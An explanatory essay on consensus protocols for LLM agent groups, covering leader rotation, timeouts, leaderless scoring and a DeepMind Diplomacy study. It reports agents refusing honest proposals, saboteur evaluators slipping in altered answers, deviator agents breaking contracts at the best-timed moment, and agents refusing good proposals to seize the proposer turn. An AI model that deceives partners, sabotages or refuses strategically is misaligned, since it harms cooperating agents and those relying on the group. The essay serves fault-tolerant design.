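If a single agent proposes for the group, the others need a way to continue when it crashes or misbehaves. *HotStuff* (Yin, Malkhi and colleagues, 2018) solves this for computers that keep copies of one record and must add entries in the same order. The protocol tolerates f faulty computers out of 3f + 1, for example two out of seven.

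Each round has one leader, known to all. The leader first asks the others for the latest proposal they know has won enough votes. It builds on the most recent of these so it doesn't undo a decision the group has already made. It then sends out its own proposal, which the others check and vote on. When five of the seven have voted for it, the leader combines their signatures into a certificate that anyone can verify. The proposal becomes final after three such votes.

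If a computer's timer runs out, the computer doubles the timer's length and reports to the next leader, according to *A Performance Analysis of BFT Consensus for Blockchains* (2024). In *Reaching Consensus in the Byzantine Empire* (2022), the leader's number is the remainder when the round number is divided by the number of computers, so no election is needed. With seven computers, for example, number 2 leads round 9.

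Suppose a third of the possible leaders are faulty and the group draws each leader at random. A round then succeeds with probability 2/3, so the expected number of rounds is

1 × 2/3 + 2 × (1/3)(2/3) + 3 × (1/3)²(2/3) + … = 1 / (2/3) = 1.5.

If each leader is chosen at random and a third of the agents are faulty, an average of 0.5 rounds time out before one succeeds. With a 60-second timeout and 20 seconds for a successful round, the average wait is 20 + 0.5 × 60 = 50 seconds. The chance that five leaders in a row are faulty is only 0.4%. A fixed rotation sets a firmer limit, because with two faulty agents out of seven, a reliable agent leads by the third turn at the latest. But a fixed rotation also lets an attacker see who will lead next and target that agent.

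The average of 1.5 rounds assumes that every reliable leader succeeds. In *HotStuff*, the other participants only check that a proposal follows the rules. Language-model agents may also refuse an honest proposal because they think it is poor. If they refuse a fifth of honest proposals, a round succeeds with probability 2/3 × 0.8 = 0.53, and the average rises to 1.9 rounds.

### Slow agents and shifting majorities

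A timeout that is too short makes a slow leader look faulty. If messages keep taking longer than the timeout, the group replaces one leader after another and never decides anything, as *Sharpedo* (2026) points out. Doubling the timeout after each replacement solves this if delays eventually stop growing, but it can take a while. A group that starts with 30 seconds and needs 200 will give up on three leaders, after 30, 60 and 120 seconds, before the fourth has enough time.

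It is hard to choose a good starting timeout for language models because their response times vary widely. Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents*, timed three models on several sets of questions. On school mathematics problems, the fastest model took 1.3 seconds and the slowest took 15.2. On competition problems, the times were 5.8 and 370.6 seconds. Leaving out the slowest model wouldn't have solved the problem, because different models were slowest in different rounds.

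In Aegean, a protocol by Ruan and colleagues, the leader continues as soon as enough agents have answered. If the leader stops responding, the others elect a new one, which continues from the most recent set of answers it can find.

Majorities among language models can also disappear. In one example, three agents answered 17, 17 and 13. After they read one another's reasoning, their answers became 13, 17 and 13, and 13 was correct. Aegean can therefore require an answer to keep its support for two rounds in a row before the group adopts it. Aegean was between 1.2 and 20 times as fast as existing methods, and its accuracy stayed within 2.5% of theirs.

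Aegean handles agents that crash, but not ones that lie. Its guarantee that answers never get worse depends on the assumption that an agent shown several answers will produce one at least as good as the best of them. Ruan and colleagues' own results contradict this assumption. DeepSeek-R1 solved 70% of the competition problems, but a small Llama model that saw its work solved only 54.4%.

### Doing without a leader

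In *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, Jo (2025) proposes a system with no leader to replace. Several worker agents answer the question at the same time. Evaluator agents then score every answer on five criteria, such as logical consistency, and the group adopts the answer with the highest combined score. The system combines the scores with the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the evaluators' scores. A minority of evaluators can't move this point very far, even with extreme scores.

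The system took about 221 seconds however many agents were faulty, while the delay in two leader-based systems grew steadily with each faulty leader. But Jo simulated the worst case for those systems, in which all the faulty leaders come first. If leaders were chosen at random, a group would meet an average of only 0.5 faulty leaders before a reliable one.

On 100 difficult test questions, the leaderless system got 71 right, compared with 64 for a two-thirds vote on a leader's answer and 50 for a majority vote. Jo didn't run these votes, and the comparison assumes that the leader always proposes the worst answer that could still pass. It therefore shows how poorly a group could do under each voting rule, not how accurate such groups usually are.

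Scoring everything also takes more model calls. Seven workers and seven evaluators need 14 calls per question, while a leader and six voters need seven per round, or about 10.5 per question on average if a third of leaders are faulty. Jo's evaluators also included Claude Sonnet 4 and o3, which are much stronger than the small models that wrote the answers, so asking one of them to answer the question might have worked just as well.

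The evaluators also made mistakes. In one example, they scored a wrong answer at 83.0 and two correct ones at 80.4 and 55.6, although the winning answer was correct. With eight honest evaluators, the system still chose a correct answer when Jo added six dishonest ones, but a saboteur's answer won when Jo added a seventh. The saboteurs' answers contained advertisements and altered numbers, which made them easier to spot than a carefully written wrong answer.

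A leaderless system makes sense when agents can answer separately and a bad answer would do serious harm. When any workable plan will do, or when leaders rarely fail, rotating the leader takes fewer resources.

### Agreements that agents break

An accepted proposal can still fail if an agent doesn't carry out its part. Kramár, Eccles and colleagues at DeepMind studied this problem in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods* (2022), using Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for control of Europe. Players can help one another's armies, but everyone moves at the same time. The researchers took agents that had learned to play without talking and gave them two ways to make agreements for the next turn.

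Under the Mutual Proposal protocol, the only agreement two agents can make is to leave each other's territory alone, and it takes effect if both propose it. Under the Propose-Choose protocol, an agent can offer each of the others a contract that specifies both agents' exact moves. Each agent then chooses one of the contracts it has offered or received, and a contract takes effect only if both agents choose it. Proposing a one-sided contract is risky, because the other agent may choose a contract with someone else.

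When contracts were binding, negotiating agents won up to 2.49 times as often as silent ones under Propose-Choose, and up to 1.56 times as often under Mutual Proposal. Kramár and colleagues then introduced agents that could break their contracts. The more sophisticated of these assumed that their partners would keep the agreement, chose their best moves on that assumption, and won two to three times as often as honest negotiators.

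The researchers tried two defences. In the first, agents stopped negotiating with any agent that had broken a contract with them, which reduced the deviators' advantage. In the second, they also tried to lower the deviator's chances of winning for the rest of the game. When most of the players imposed such sanctions, deviators won less often than the sanctioning players.

Kramár and colleagues tuned a deviator to choose the best time to break contracts with six sanctioning agents. It kept at least 99.7% of its contracts and won only 1.0–1.7% more often than the others. Under Mutual Proposal, it broke contracts on turn 82 on average, in games that lasted about 101 turns. By then its opponents had little power or time to retaliate. An agent about to leave a rotation has the same incentive to break agreements, and a deposit can help in both cases.

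Imposing sanctions also hurts an agent's own results, so agents that keep learning may stop imposing them. *AI for the board game Diplomacy* (Bachrach and Kramár, 2022) suggests addressing this by playing repeatedly with the same opponents or tracking reputations.

These deviators broke agreements because they gained from it, whereas language-model agents may break them by mistake, like the dining philosophers whose messages arrived late. Punishing agents for mistakes wouldn't make them more reliable. It would be better to have a program carry out the accepted plan, or at least block any action that conflicts with it.

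### Settings to fix in advance

A designer can start from measured response times when setting the timeout. If each of seven agents answers in time 90% of the time, independently of the others, all seven answer in time in only 48% of rounds, but at least five do in 97%. A rule that needs five answers can therefore use a much shorter timeout than one that needs all seven. Each message should carry its round number, so that a late acceptance doesn't count towards a newer proposal.

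If each round succeeds with probability 2/3, a limit of four rounds leaves a 1.2% chance of failure, and a limit of five leaves 0.4%. The group should stop sooner if the same proposals keep coming back, because more rounds are unlikely to help. When the agents have different interests and know the limit, whoever proposes last gains bargaining power, so the designer should choose that proposer at random.

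**Next proposer.** Every agent should be able to work out who proposes next from the round number, without further messages. In groups of three or more, giving the next turn to whoever refused is risky, because an agent could then refuse good proposals just to become the proposer.

The fallback outcome has to be something the agents can do without further agreement. For two cars at a tunnel, "the eastbound car goes first" is a better fallback than "both cars wait" because it gets both cars through. But a fallback that favours one side gives that side a reason to stall, so the designer may prefer to alternate between two fallbacks in a published order.

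A negotiation should also end with a clear record of what happened. The protocol in *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* (2026) always finishes with either a commitment or an abort labelled by type, even if faulty agents withhold their signatures. The log needs the time, sender and round number of every message, along with each agent's vote and its later action. These entries distinguish faults that look the same from outside:

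| Fault | What the log contains |
|---|---|
| Crashed proposer | No proposal, and no later messages from that agent |
| Timeout too short | Valid proposals from several agents, just after the timer ran out |
| Poor proposals | Prompt refusals from several agents, with similar reasons |
| Agent that blocks everything | One agent refusing every proposer, even when it would gain over its fallback |
| Stalled negotiation | Prompt messages, but the same few proposals again and again |
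| Unstable majority | Agents that accept a plan in one round and reject it in the next |
| Dishonest proposer | Two different signed proposals from one agent in the same round |
| Broken agreement | An action that differs from the plan the agent accepted |

Before relying on these entries, the designer should cause each fault on purpose, for instance by silencing the proposer or delaying one agent's vote until the next round. The test should check that the group recovers within the retry limit and that someone who sees only the log can identify the fault.
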